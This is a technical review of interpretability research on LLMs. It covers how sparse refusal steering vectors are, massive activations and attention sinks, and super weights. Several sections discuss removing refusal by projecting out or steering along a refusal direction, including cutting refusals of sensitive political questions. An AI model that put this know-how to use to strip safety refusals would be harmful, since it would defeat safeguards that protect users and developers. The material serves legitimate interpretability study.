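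Random circuits twice as large as the chosen one recovered less than 10 per cent of the effect, and the edges outside the chosen circuit recovered almost none. The three kinds of refusal vector had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 per cent or more, and a circuit found with one vector worked for the others.

When the researchers trimmed the three vectors by gradient, the coordinates they kept also overlapped more than expected by chance. They concluded that different methods converge on a shared set of important dimensions. This is weaker evidence about the vectors than it seems, because the gradient measures how the later layers respond, and all three vectors pass through the same later layers. We'd expect some overlap even if the vectors had little in common.

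Steering affects what the attention heads copy from earlier tokens more than how much weight they give each token. In Gemma and Llama, fixing the attention weights at their unsteered values reduced the steering effect by only 9 percentage points on average, while fixing the information available for copying reduced it by 72 points. Removing only the vector's direct contribution to that information reduced the effect by 54 points, and removing its direct contribution to the inputs of the feed-forward blocks reduced it by 45.

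This helps to explain how the size of an entry and its effect can come apart. For fixed attention weights, copying is a linear operation apart from the overall rescaling by the normalisation layer. Up to that scale, the steering vector s contributes

(s ⊙ γ) W

to a head's output, where γ is the list of learned gains that the normalisation layer applies to each coordinate, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and W is the head's copying matrix. A coordinate's effect depends on its gain and on its row of W as well as on its entry in s.

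Suppose the steering vector is (4, 2, 2, 1) and the output's gradients with respect to the four coordinates are 0.1, 0.1, 3 and 0.1. The coordinates then contribute 0.4, 0.2, 6 and 0.1 to the effect. The third entry, which has the largest gradient, holds only 16 per cent of the vector's squared length, but keeping it alone would preserve 90 per cent of the effect. Keeping only the largest entry would preserve 6 per cent. The effect is concentrated in one coordinate because the output is much more sensitive to that coordinate, even though the vector itself is not especially sparse.

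Llama's refusal vector may similarly be fairly dense, with later layers responding much more strongly to a few of its coordinates than to the rest. This is a guess, because the study doesn't test whether the nine coordinates have unusual gains.

### Steering fewer sublayers

Researchers can also keep the whole vector but apply it in fewer places. Projection usually removes refusal by taking the refusal direction out of the residual stream at one layer. Siu and colleagues instead took it out of the outputs of individual sublayers before that point, and looked for a small group that would reproduce the effect. They chose each group using 463 prompts and tested it on 512 others. The counts in the table are out of all the components before the chosen layer, including the embedding, and the effects are relative to the usual method.

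| Model | Sublayers steered | Effect kept | Effect of steering only the others | Effect kept with about half the coordinates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 | 88% | 2% | 86% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11 of 29 | 97% | 3% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 11 of 39 | 91% | 35% | 88% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 10 of 35 | 101% | 18% | 99% |

These groups are smaller than the full set of sublayers but not tiny, and they aren't unique. At the start of the search, leaving out any single sublayer made almost no difference in any model. When several sublayers were equally dispensable, the order of removal was arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the search, breaking these ties at random. Depending on the model, 8 to 12 sublayers appeared in every version of the group, while the other members differed. Success rates on the test prompts varied by less than 3 percentage points between versions.

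The size of the group depends more on where the search stops. Siu and colleagues report variation across settings of about five points. This holds for most settings, but with a looser first-stage filter, the groups in three models shrank to between 20 and 24 per cent of the components, and the success rate fell by 13 to 20 points. The figure of 28 to 48 per cent therefore reflects a choice about how much of the effect to give up.

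The fourth column is weaker evidence than it seems that the chosen sublayers are special. The other sublayers are more numerous and achieve little, but this may be partly because their combined contribution falls just short of what is needed. The chosen groups account for 50 to 63 per cent of the refusal direction, which leaves 37 to 50 per cent to the others. When Siu and colleagues trimmed coordinates, the steering effect dropped sharply once the remaining ones held less than about half of the squared length. In Qwen, where the other sublayers still produced a third of the effect, the refusal signal is clearly spread more widely.

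A sublayer's contribution to the refusal direction is also a poor guide to its importance. Feed-forward blocks make up 32 of the 45 sublayers in the four groups, but the largest contributions came from attention blocks. These generally pushed towards refusal on harmful prompts and pushed less, or in the opposite direction, on harmless ones. Feed-forward blocks tended to push towards refusal on both. Two of Qwen's feed-forward blocks contributed negatively to the direction overall, yet leaving one of them out of the steered group lowered the success rate by about 10 points.

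### Does steering fewer sublayers do less damage?

In one model, Phi-4-mini, steering fewer components reduced accuracy much less. When Siu and colleagues steered every sublayer before the chosen layer, accuracy fell by 22 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 28 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When they steered only about half the coordinates in the 11 chosen sublayers, accuracy fell by 2 points on MMLU and 1 point on GSM8K.

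The other three models lost little accuracy either way. Their scores changed by between +0.1 and −1.6 points when the researchers steered everything, and by between +0.4 and −3.0 points when they steered only the smaller group. Across all four models, the smaller intervention did no more damage than the full one in ten of twelve comparisons of accuracy and of how well the models predicted ordinary text, though most of its advantage came from Phi-4-mini.

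The smaller intervention used both fewer sublayers and fewer coordinates, so we can't tell which of these reduced the damage to Phi-4-mini. Siu and colleagues also compared its success with that of projection at a single layer, but its damage with that of steering every earlier sublayer, which is not the usual method and changes the model in many more places. The results therefore show that steering everything can be wasteful, but not that steering a chosen group does less harm than the usual method.

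### Half the coordinates

They also claim that about half the coordinates carry the refusal signal. When they steered the whole residual stream with only the coordinates that hold 95 per cent of the direction's squared length, they preserved 97 to 102 per cent of the effect. But as we have seen, a dense vector would need barely more coordinates to reach that share. Similarly, at a 90 per cent share, the refusal directions needed 40 to 43 per cent of their coordinates, compared with 44 per cent for a Gaussian vector.

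One appendix table gives Qwen's threshold as 97.5 per cent instead of 95, but the paper's other figures for Qwen are consistent with 95. If 97.5 were correct, Qwen's direction would be clearly more concentrated, because a Gaussian vector would need 64 per cent of its entries to reach that threshold.

The behavioural results also look like those of a dense vector. Steering with only the largest 10 per cent of coordinates kept up to half of the full vector's effect. In a Gaussian vector, which is dense, the largest 10 per cent of coordinates hold 44 per cent of the squared length.

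In the first of two controls, Siu and colleagues steered with only the smallest entries of the vector. These sets contained 46 to 60 per cent of the coordinates, about as many as the successful sets, but produced 1 to 15 per cent of the normal effect. The researchers concluded that which coordinates are used matters more than how many.

But a large number of small entries still makes a short vector. These sets are exactly what remained after the researchers took out the largest entries, so they hold only 5 or 10 per cent of the squared length. To see what this does to a projection, let r̂ be the refusal direction with length 1, and let m be a mask that is 1 for the coordinates we keep and 0 for the rest. The trimmed projection is

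x ← x − (x · r̂)(m ⊙ r̂)

If the kept entries hold a norm share of s, the dot product of r̂ with m ⊙ r̂ is s. The amount left along r̂ is therefore

(1 − s)(x · r̂)

Keeping the largest half of the entries gives an s of 0.95, so 5 per cent of the component survives, while keeping the smallest half gives an s of 0.05, so 95 per cent survives. For example, take the direction r = (4, 2, 2, 1) and the activation x = (9, 4, 2, 2), whose component along r̂ is 10 units. Keeping the three largest entries of r subtracts (8, 4, 4, 0) from x and leaves 0.4 units. Keeping only the smallest entry subtracts (0, 0, 0, 2) and leaves 9.6 units. The second version removes little of the refusal component, and it would fail in the same way for any vector, sparse or dense.

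The paper also describes a version in which the mask limits which coordinates the projection reads but not which ones it changes. In both versions, the average gap between harmful and harmless activations along r̂ shrinks by exactly the share s.

A random half of the coordinates would have been a better control, because it has as many coordinates as the largest half and still has a substantial length. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test by adding only a random 44 to 48 per cent of the vector's entries. These subsets kept most of the vector's power to remove refusal in Llama and Qwen, and about 70 per cent of it in Gemma. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the signal occupies one particular half of the coordinates.

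The second control was the rotation test described earlier, in which Siu and colleagues rotated the refusal direction but not the activations. In a model with 4,000 coordinates, projecting out the rotated direction would remove on average only one part in 4,000 of the refusal component, even before trimming. The failure can't be attributed to trimming unless the untrimmed rotated direction still worked, and they do not report testing it.

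Neither control seems to have had much effect. Within each model, the two gave similarly low results, at about 1 to 2 per cent of the normal effect in Gemma and Phi-4-mini and 11 to 15 per cent in Mistral and Qwen. We would expect this if the steering had no effect and each model answered a few harmful requests anyway.

The researchers' interpretation, that refusal lines up with a limited number of the model's axes, still has some support. A large entry in a difference in means marks a coordinate where harmful and harmless prompts differ a lot, so choosing the largest entries is a sensible way to look for the signal. Each of their directions has at least one outlying entry, ordinary training gives the residual stream special axes, and half the coordinates are enough for steering to work. But the controls don't establish that keeping half would work less well, or that the right half would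 be harder to find, in any other set of axes.

### A refusal vector described as dense

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Refusal Steering*, a study of Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model that often refuses politically sensitive questions about China. They called their steering vector relatively dense, with 1.9 per cent of its total magnitude in its ten largest coordinates.

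If "magnitude" means the sum of the entries' absolute values, we can compare the reported share with that of a Gaussian vector. In a Gaussian vector, entries more than t standard deviations from zero hold e^(−t²/2) of the total. For the top ten of 2,048 entries, t is about 2.8 and the share is 1.9 per cent, the same as the reported figure. For the top ten of 4,096 entries, the share would be 1.0 per cent. In either case, no small group of coordinates dominates the vector.

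This vector isn't a plain difference in means, however. García-Ferrero and colleagues adjusted the difference to give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot among prompts that the model answers:

v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (difference in means)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of those activations and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the difference in means is (4, 2, 2, 1) and the coordinates vary independently with variances of 16, 1, 1 and 1, the result is proportional to (0.25, 2, 2, 1) when λ is negligible, so the largest entry becomes the smallest. A coordinate that varies widely between prompts would shrink relative to the others in this way, so an adjusted vector can look dense even if the plain difference in means has outliers.

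The vector was dense but still selective. Steering with this kind of vector at 16 layers cut refusals of sensitive political questions from 92 to 24 per cent, while the model still refused 99 per cent of plainly harmful requests. Steering was less selective in two models with 4 billion parameters, where refusals of harmful requests fell from 98 or 99 per cent to 78 per cent in one and 55 per cent in the other. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent different kinds of refusal too similarly for steering to separate them.

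They also present the vector's density as a complication for the finding that a single direction controls refusal, but the two are compatible.

### A test that could settle the question

All of these studies trim vectors in the model's own axes. To find out whether those axes matter, an experimenter could trim the same vector in random axes and compare the results. Let Q be a random rotation and r the steering vector. The experimenter rotates r, sets all but the k largest entries of the rotated vector to zero, and then rotates back:

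u = Qᵀ(m ⊙ Qr)

The mask m now marks the k largest entries of Qr. The vector u is a trimmed version of r that the unmodified model can use directly, and its cosine with r is still the square root of its norm share. The entries of u in the model's own axes are generally all nonzero. If u steers as well as the vector trimmed in the usual way, the model's own axes have no special role.

The test is informative when k, the number of coordinates kept, is small enough that a dense vector should fail. With half the coordinates, steering would almost certainly work in both the original and the rotated axes. The experimenter should also repeat the test with several rotations, compare vectors that keep the same share of the norm as well as vectors that keep the same number of entries, and report the steering strength.

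For trimming by gradient, the experimenter would also rotate the gradient and keep the coordinates where the rotated gradient is largest. This would test whether Llama's nine coordinates are special. If the model's own axes matter, nine coordinates chosen after a random rotation should supply only about 3 per cent of the original push, and the model should keep refusing. If they removed refusal as well as the original nine, the result would mean only that this model stops refusing after a very small push.

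## What are massive activations, and do they carry information about behaviour?

A handful of numbers in a language model's residual stream can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In many models, setting these massive activations to zero ruins the model completely. But their values are nearly the same for every prompt, so they have little effect on which behaviour a prompt produces. The model mostly uses them as constants, so its dependence on them is not a clear case of sparse control over behaviour.

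### A few enormous numbers

The term comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. The hidden state here means the residual stream vectors of all the tokens at one layer. For a short sentence in LLaMA2-7B, the hidden state contained about 40,000 activations, of which at most four were massive. The largest had a magnitude of about 2,000, which was about 10,000 times the median of 0.2.

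These values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B they appeared in coordinates 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token, whatever that token was. Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

In one LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the two largest values were 2,622 and 1,547. If both belong to the first token, they account for more than 95 per cent of the squared length of that token's activation vector. No steering vector in the previous section is nearly as concentrated. In a Gaussian vector with 4,096 entries, the two largest would account for 0.7 per cent.

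A massive activation is a single value at one coordinate and one token, unlike the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, which are whole coordinates that are large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied the 2022 definition by counting a coordinate as an outlier feature if its size exceeded 6 in more than 25 per cent of layers and at more than 6 per cent of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. Later papers don't always distinguish massive activations from outlier features.

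### Zero and mean

In the key experiment, the researchers changed only the massive activations, and only at the layer where they first appear. They set these activations either to zero or to their average over 100 text sequences, then let the model continue as usual. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and general knowledge.

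| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing four massive activations reduced the smaller model to guessing, which would score about 40 per cent on these tests. Zeroing four activations of median size did no harm. But setting the massive activations to their average values made almost no difference.

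Zeroing a massive activation shows whether the model depends on its rough size. Setting it to its mean shows whether the model depends on how it varies between prompts. A component can select a behaviour only if its value differs between prompts that call for different behaviours and the model responds to that difference. Massive activations don't meet this condition, at least on these measures. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a bias term, the constant b in y = Wx + b.

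Activation patching would also give a very different result from zeroing, because it replaces a value with the one from another prompt. If a massive activation is 2,560 on a harmful prompt and 2,550 on a harmless one, swapping the values changes almost nothing, so the necessity score is close to zero. Zeroing the activation leaves the model unable to refuse or answer. A study that counts every non-refusal as a success could record the resulting gibberish as a loss of refusal.

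### How a massive activation forms

Massive activations emerge abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that they emerge in a single layer, in models of several sizes and families. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains the steps that produce them in Llama and Qwen models, and calls a token with massive activations a spike token.

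The process depends more on a token's position than on its meaning. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This transformation moves the token's vector towards a particular trigger direction. In each of the seven models the researchers tested, more than 98 per cent of vocabulary items became spike tokens when placed first, but the same items rarely did so later in a text. Full stops and line breaks can also become spike tokens, because they attend mostly to themselves in many early-layer heads.

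An early feed-forward block then amplifies the vector. In most current models, each neuron in such a block takes two dot products of the normalised input h with its weights, g and u. Its activation is

SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is almost equal to g, so the activation is roughly g × u. Both factors grow with the input, so doubling the input quadruples their product. Adding up the neurons makes each output coordinate k a quadratic function of h. In the coordinates with massive activations, one direction s dominates this function:

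yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)²

The constant λₖ depends only on the weights and is very large in these coordinates, partly because the block's output matrix contains unusually large weights. These are related to the super weights discussed in the next section. Normalisation gives h a length of about √d, so the output is about λₖ d cos²θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. A token with a cosine of 0.8 therefore gets 256 times the output of a token with a cosine of 0.05.

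The affected coordinates share nearly the same direction s, so they become massive together, and the constants λₖ determine their ratios. The LLaMA2-7B values from 2024 fit this well. The two largest (2,622 and 1,547) have a ratio of 1.69, and the next two (802 and 477), which presumably belong to the other spike token, have a ratio of 1.68.

The residual stream carries these values forward. Later blocks also add to the same coordinates, but the amounts are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values hardly change. Near the end of the model, one or more blocks cancel these values by adding others of similar size and opposite sign.

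In between, normalisation makes the spike tokens nearly identical. Before a sublayer reads the residual stream, normalisation divides the token's vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, which is 64 in a model with 4,096 coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the two large entries of a spike token average 2,557 and −1,507. If the other entries are about 0.2, the vector's length is about 2,968. Ignoring the learned gains, normalisation turns the two large entries into 55 and −32.5 and the others into 0.004, so the sublayer receives almost no information specific to the token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the vectors of different spike tokens vary before the amplifying block but have cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

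Normalisation also helps to explain why setting the values to their mean is harmless. Across 100 sequences, the two largest values in LLaMA2-7B had standard deviations of 141 and 83. These are hundreds of times the size of a typical activation, but each is only 5.5 per cent of that value's mean. If the two values grow and shrink together, dividing by the activation vector's length removes nearly all of the variation.

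### From massive activations to attention sinks

The spike tokens then become attention sinks, which are tokens with little meaning that receive a large share of attention. An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token available to it, and a softmax function turns the results into weights that add up to 1. A spike token's normalised vector has only a few sizeable entries, so its key is nearly the same in every prompt. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other tokens, so the spike token gets most of the weight.

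In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the spike tokens from layer 3 onwards. The heads copy nearly the same vector from them to every token that attends to them, and this vector is very similar across prompts, so the attention block in effect adds a constant. A head's attention weights have to add up to 1, so when no earlier token is useful, the weight can go harmlessly to the spike tokens. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes a related proposal that this attention pattern also keeps the vectors of different tokens from blending together too much as they pass through the layers.

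*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator* (Li, 2026) tested this chain of causes in three models. Li set the three coordinates with the largest activations to zero or to their median, in every layer and at every token. In Llama-3-8B, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 67.5 to 4.9 per cent, while the attention that tokens paid to themselves and to the previous token hardly changed. In two older designs, GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the sink remained.

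But all three models became much worse at predicting text. Llama's loss rose from 3.2 to 14.1, higher than the 11.8 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Holding three random coordinates fixed instead raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model. A missing sink can't explain the damage to GPT-2 and Pythia, so these coordinates must matter there for some other reason. The experiment used only eight sequences, and it also changed the coordinates at ordinary tokens, where they may do something else.

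### A direction or a single coordinate?

In October 2026, Mao and colleagues proposed a simpler trigger for massive activations, a single coordinate they call the massive activation gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the feed-forward block of the second layer creates the massive activations. In one example, coordinate 894 of the block's input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other coordinate was smaller than 2. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.0.

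They tested the idea by feeding the block random vectors that contained a few large entries. Moving the largest entry to coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They also proved that when one input coordinate has a very large value x, the block's output approaches

y ≈ x² (α₁ω₁ + α₂ω₂ + …)

where ωⱼ is the direction in which neuron j writes and αⱼ depends only on the weights. For coordinate 894, a single neuron out of 8,192 has 99.98 per cent of the squared size of all the coefficients α. This is the extremely concentrated vector from the discussion of sparsity measures. The neuron's own output weights are concentrated in the coordinates that become massive. The researchers found a gating coordinate in five other models with up to 32 billion parameters, where two or three neurons shared the role.

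Mao and colleagues also criticise the account that Sun, Canziani and colleagues published in March 2026, because it assumes that SiLU(g) is close to g. If that assumption holds, the vector of SiLU outputs across all neurons should have a cosine similarity close to 1 with the vector of g values. The similarity was 0.97 in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.30 in QwQ-32B and 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The assumption clearly fails for the neurons as a whole, but this may not matter much for the conclusion. SiLU suppresses neurons with negative g, which lowers the cosine, but the few neurons that produce the massive activations have large positive g, where the approximation is good. The formula of Mao and colleagues relies on the same fact. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the trigger direction. In models that process images as well as text, they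 computed the direction with the exact SiLU function, and it matched the direction from the approximation with a cosine of at least 0.999 in every case. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they mostly examined different blocks from the ones in dispute.

In the approximation, (s · h)² is the same for h and −h, but the real block responds strongly to only one of them. The gating coordinate has to be large and positive in three of the six models that Mao and colleagues tested, and large and negative in the other three. The two accounts are otherwise compatible, because a single coordinate is a direction with one nonzero entry.

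A large value in coordinate 894 can be enough to trigger the massive activations, but the attention sink doesn't depend on it. The researchers set the coordinate to various values at the first token of ten sentences and measured attention in the next layer. The first token received about 89 per cent of the attention both at the coordinate's usual value of about 8.8 and at zero. Its share fell to 46 per cent only when the coordinate was −7.5 or lower, where the massive activations disappeared.

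### Which models break without them?

The original zero-and-mean experiment covered two language models from the same family. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated it on many more. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of them.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
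| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Setting the massive activations to their mean was harmless in every model, so the finding that they are nearly constant applies much more generally. Zeroing them destroyed some models' performance and hardly affected others, even within the Gemma family.

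The researchers found no reliable way to predict which models would break. The damage tended to be greater in models whose massive activations appeared suddenly in the first few layers, stayed constant and disappeared suddenly at the end, but Gemma 7B broke without following this pattern. Size is a poor guide even to whether a model depends on an activation, since an activation can evidently be thousands of times larger than its neighbours and still matter little to the model's performance.

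### Training models without them

Researchers can also prevent massive activations by changing a model's design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
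| Standard | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| A fixed gate on each head | 10.1 | 41% | 1,884 |
| Standard, trained only to predict tokens after the first 1,024 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

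Attention sinks don't require massive activations. Replacing normalisation with a bounded function cut the largest activation by 96 per cent and made sinks more common. Training only on long contexts made sinks rarer and the largest activation ten times larger. The two usually occur together, apparently because normalisation in the standard design turns a few huge values into a convenient fixed key.

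Gated attention reduces both massive activations and attention sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues took the idea from 2025 work by Qiu and colleagues. A gate multiplies an attention head's output by a number that the model computes from the current token's vector. This can shut off the head's output when it isn't useful, so the head no longer needs a sink to do that. A fixed gate doesn't help, because its value doesn't change with the text.

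In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues tried to supply the constant directly by giving each attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. Massive activations disappeared, and the model performed just as well. When Owen and colleagues tried this in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512, and average accuracy fell from 50.3 to 49.6 per cent. Combining the extra keys and values with a method that limits the spread of the weights reduced the largest activation to 158 and raised accuracy to 52.0 per cent, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens.

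Owen and colleagues also found no massive activations in the publicly released model OLMo 2 7B. Like the models with changed optimisers described earlier, it works well without them, so any information about its behaviour must be stored elsewhere.

### Signs that they carry information about the task

The best evidence that massive activations matter more for some tasks than others comes from hybrid models. These replace most of the usual "full" attention layers with linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a memory of fixed size and takes less compute. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, found that massive activations in these models tend to peak immediately before each full attention layer and shrink afterwards. Across five kinds of linear attention, this was where the peak came in more than 99 per cent of cases.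 When the researchers trained models with the full attention layer in a different place, the peak moved with it.

They then zeroed the first token's four largest values before every full attention layer, in six models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6 to 29.4 per cent, but the drop varied widely between tasks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 66.8 per cent. On the hardest of three tests that require finding a detail hidden in a long text, it fell from 36.9 to 4.3 per cent.

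We would expect this pattern if the values contained information that retrieval needs, but there is a simpler explanation. These models have only two to eight full attention layers out of 24, and finding a detail far back in the text probably depends on those layers more than everyday reasoning does. Removing a constant that those layers rely on would then damage retrieval most, even if the constant contained no information about the text.

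Setting the values to their usual mean would help to separate these explanations, but Su and colleagues instead replaced each value with its average over the tokens of the same prompt. Most of those tokens have no massive activation, so the replacement was probably much smaller than the usual value at the first token. Average accuracy on four retrieval tasks fell from 28.9 to 21.9 per cent in one model and from 47.1 to 21.9 per cent in another. This confirms that the size of the values matters, but it doesn't show that their variation matters.

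Su and colleagues also kept the values large in the layers between full attention layers, where they would normally shrink. Average accuracy on the four retrieval tasks rose from 35.3 to 37.1 per cent across the six models. In the two models where they ran controls, making the same edit to random coordinates or to a token that wasn't a sink had almost no effect. This is good evidence that massive activations help retrieval. But the edit followed the same rule for every question and didn't depend on the answer, so the gain could come from making a useful constant persist through more layers.

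Models that process images offer a better test, because their massive activations do vary with the input. Ngnawé and colleagues examined 25 such models and found massive activations at image tokens in ten of them, on 1.7 to 100 per cent of images depending on the model. The affected tokens tend to be those that have least in common with the rest of the image. The presence and position of these activations therefore carry a little information about the image.

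The models' answers hardly depend on massive activations, though. Removing the trigger direction from the input of the block that creates these activations eliminated them in six of the ten models and made them rarer in the other four. After this removal, 1,599 of 1,600 yes-or-no answers in eight of the models stayed the same. Changing each pixel by at most one brightness level out of 255 often created or removed a massive activation, but 93 to 100 per cent of yes-or-no answers stayed the same.

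The other two models, Pixtral-12B and Molmo2-8B, are exceptions. Pixtral wrote the same caption as before for only 13 per cent of images after the researchers removed the trigger direction, compared with 63 per cent after they removed a random one. For Molmo2 the figures were 53 and 88 per cent. Something about these activations affects the wording in both models. Pixtral's scores for captioning and question answering both improved after the trigger direction was removed. Ngnawé and colleagues leave open what the activations do.

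In text models, too, the positions of massive activations can depend on the content. Owen and colleagues found them at words such as "polished" and "cold" in some Gemma 3 models and Falcon 7B. Their values could still be constant wherever they occur, and setting them to their mean didn't harm these models either. But that test left their positions unchanged, so it can't rule out that the positions matter.

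The constancy of these activations may slightly hurt performance. Shi and colleagues argue that a fixed vector at the first token limits how well attention can adapt to the text. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, they removed some of the coordinates that normalisation amplifies most before the attention blocks received them. This weakened the attention sinks and raised accuracy on five tests by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. These small gains are consistent with the view that the activations mostly carry a constant.

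These studies measured text prediction, general ability and answers about images, but didn't test whether massive activations affect refusal or tone. A direct test would be to copy the massive activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one and see whether the model starts to refuse. It probably wouldn't, because their values barely differ between prompts.

### How they can make a steering vector look sparse

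Massive activations can mislead researchers who are looking for sparse control. If a huge value appears more often in one set of prompts than in the other, it can dominate the difference in means. A huge value that is the same on both sets cancels out.

Suppose researchers compare the mean activations of two sets of 100 prompts in a model with 4,096 coordinates. At the token they measure, one coordinate is 2,500 on two prompts in the first set and close to zero on all the other prompts. The two means then differ by 50 at that coordinate. If they differ by about 0.2 at every other coordinate, this one coordinate accounts for 94 per cent of the difference vector's squared length. The vector looks extremely sparse, although the coordinate may have nothing to do with the behaviour.

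For most text models the risk is probably small, because massive activations mostly occur near the start of a text and researchers usually measure refusal near the end of the prompt. The risk is greater for models that process images, where small changes to an image can create or move massive activations. Ngnawé and colleagues warn that such changes could affect studies of refusal directions while barely changing the model's answers. Researchers can check for the problem by looking at individual prompts, because a few enormous values in a coordinate produce a large difference in means but almost no difference in medians.

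## Can changing one weight or a few neurons break a model?

Changing one weight or a few neurons can break many models. Setting one particular weight to zero can leave a model with billions of weights unable to write a sentence, and in other models removing a handful of neurons has the same effect. Most of these components help produce the massive activations described in the last section, which the model uses to process almost any text. Removing them damages nearly everything the model does, and no study has found that they select particular behaviours.

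### One weight in Llama-7B

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "super weight" for a single weight whose removal makes a model's output collapse. In Llama-7B, it is in the second matrix (the down-projection) of the third layer's feed-forward block. The researchers set this weight to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on seven tests. For comparison, they zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights instead.

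| Change to Llama-7B | Perplexity | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.67 | 70.1% |
| 7,000 other weights set to zero | 6.08 | 69.2% |
| Super weight set to zero | 1,211 | 35.1% |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 721 | 50.1% |

Most of the tests are multiple choice, so 35 per cent is close to guessing. Accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 per cent on the one test where guessing doesn't help, which asks for the last word of a passage.

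To see how one weight can matter this much, consider coordinate j of the block's output, where nₖ is the activation of neuron k and Wⱼₖ is its weight for that coordinate:

yⱼ = n₁Wⱼ₁ + n₂Wⱼ₂ + …

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 400 and a weight of 2, while the other 11,007 neurons have activations of about 0.1 and weights of about 0.02, with random signs. The first neuron contributes 800 to the output and the others contribute about 0.2 in total, so the output is almost entirely the product of one activation and one weight. Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, but a large weight has little effect if its neuron is barely active.

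The product is a massive activation, and zeroing the super weight reduced it by 75 per cent. To test whether this reduction explained the damage, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the massive activation at the layer where it first appears. They report that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, but the true figure may be lower. On two of the seven tests, the restored scores match the original ones to two decimal places, which is surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721 and could be a copying error. The other five tests recovered only 31 per cent of the lost accuracy. The super weight affects its coordinate at every token, so part of the damage may come from tokens that never had a massive activation.

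Without the super weight, the model defaults to common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with 81 per cent probability. The damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9 per cent.

Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have between one and three super weights. OLMo-7B has four and Phi-3-mini has six, but Phi-3-mini's six connect just two neurons to the same three coordinates, so one could equally say that two neurons are critical. Most super weights are in the first few layers, though one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 25 of 32. The super weights were in the same places in the versions fine-tuned to follow instructions that the researchers checked. The only super weight in LLaMA2-7B writes to coordinate 2533, and the only one in LLaMA2-13B writes to coordinate 4743. Both are among the coordinates where Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive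 activations.

### Five neurons in a model with 405 billion parameters

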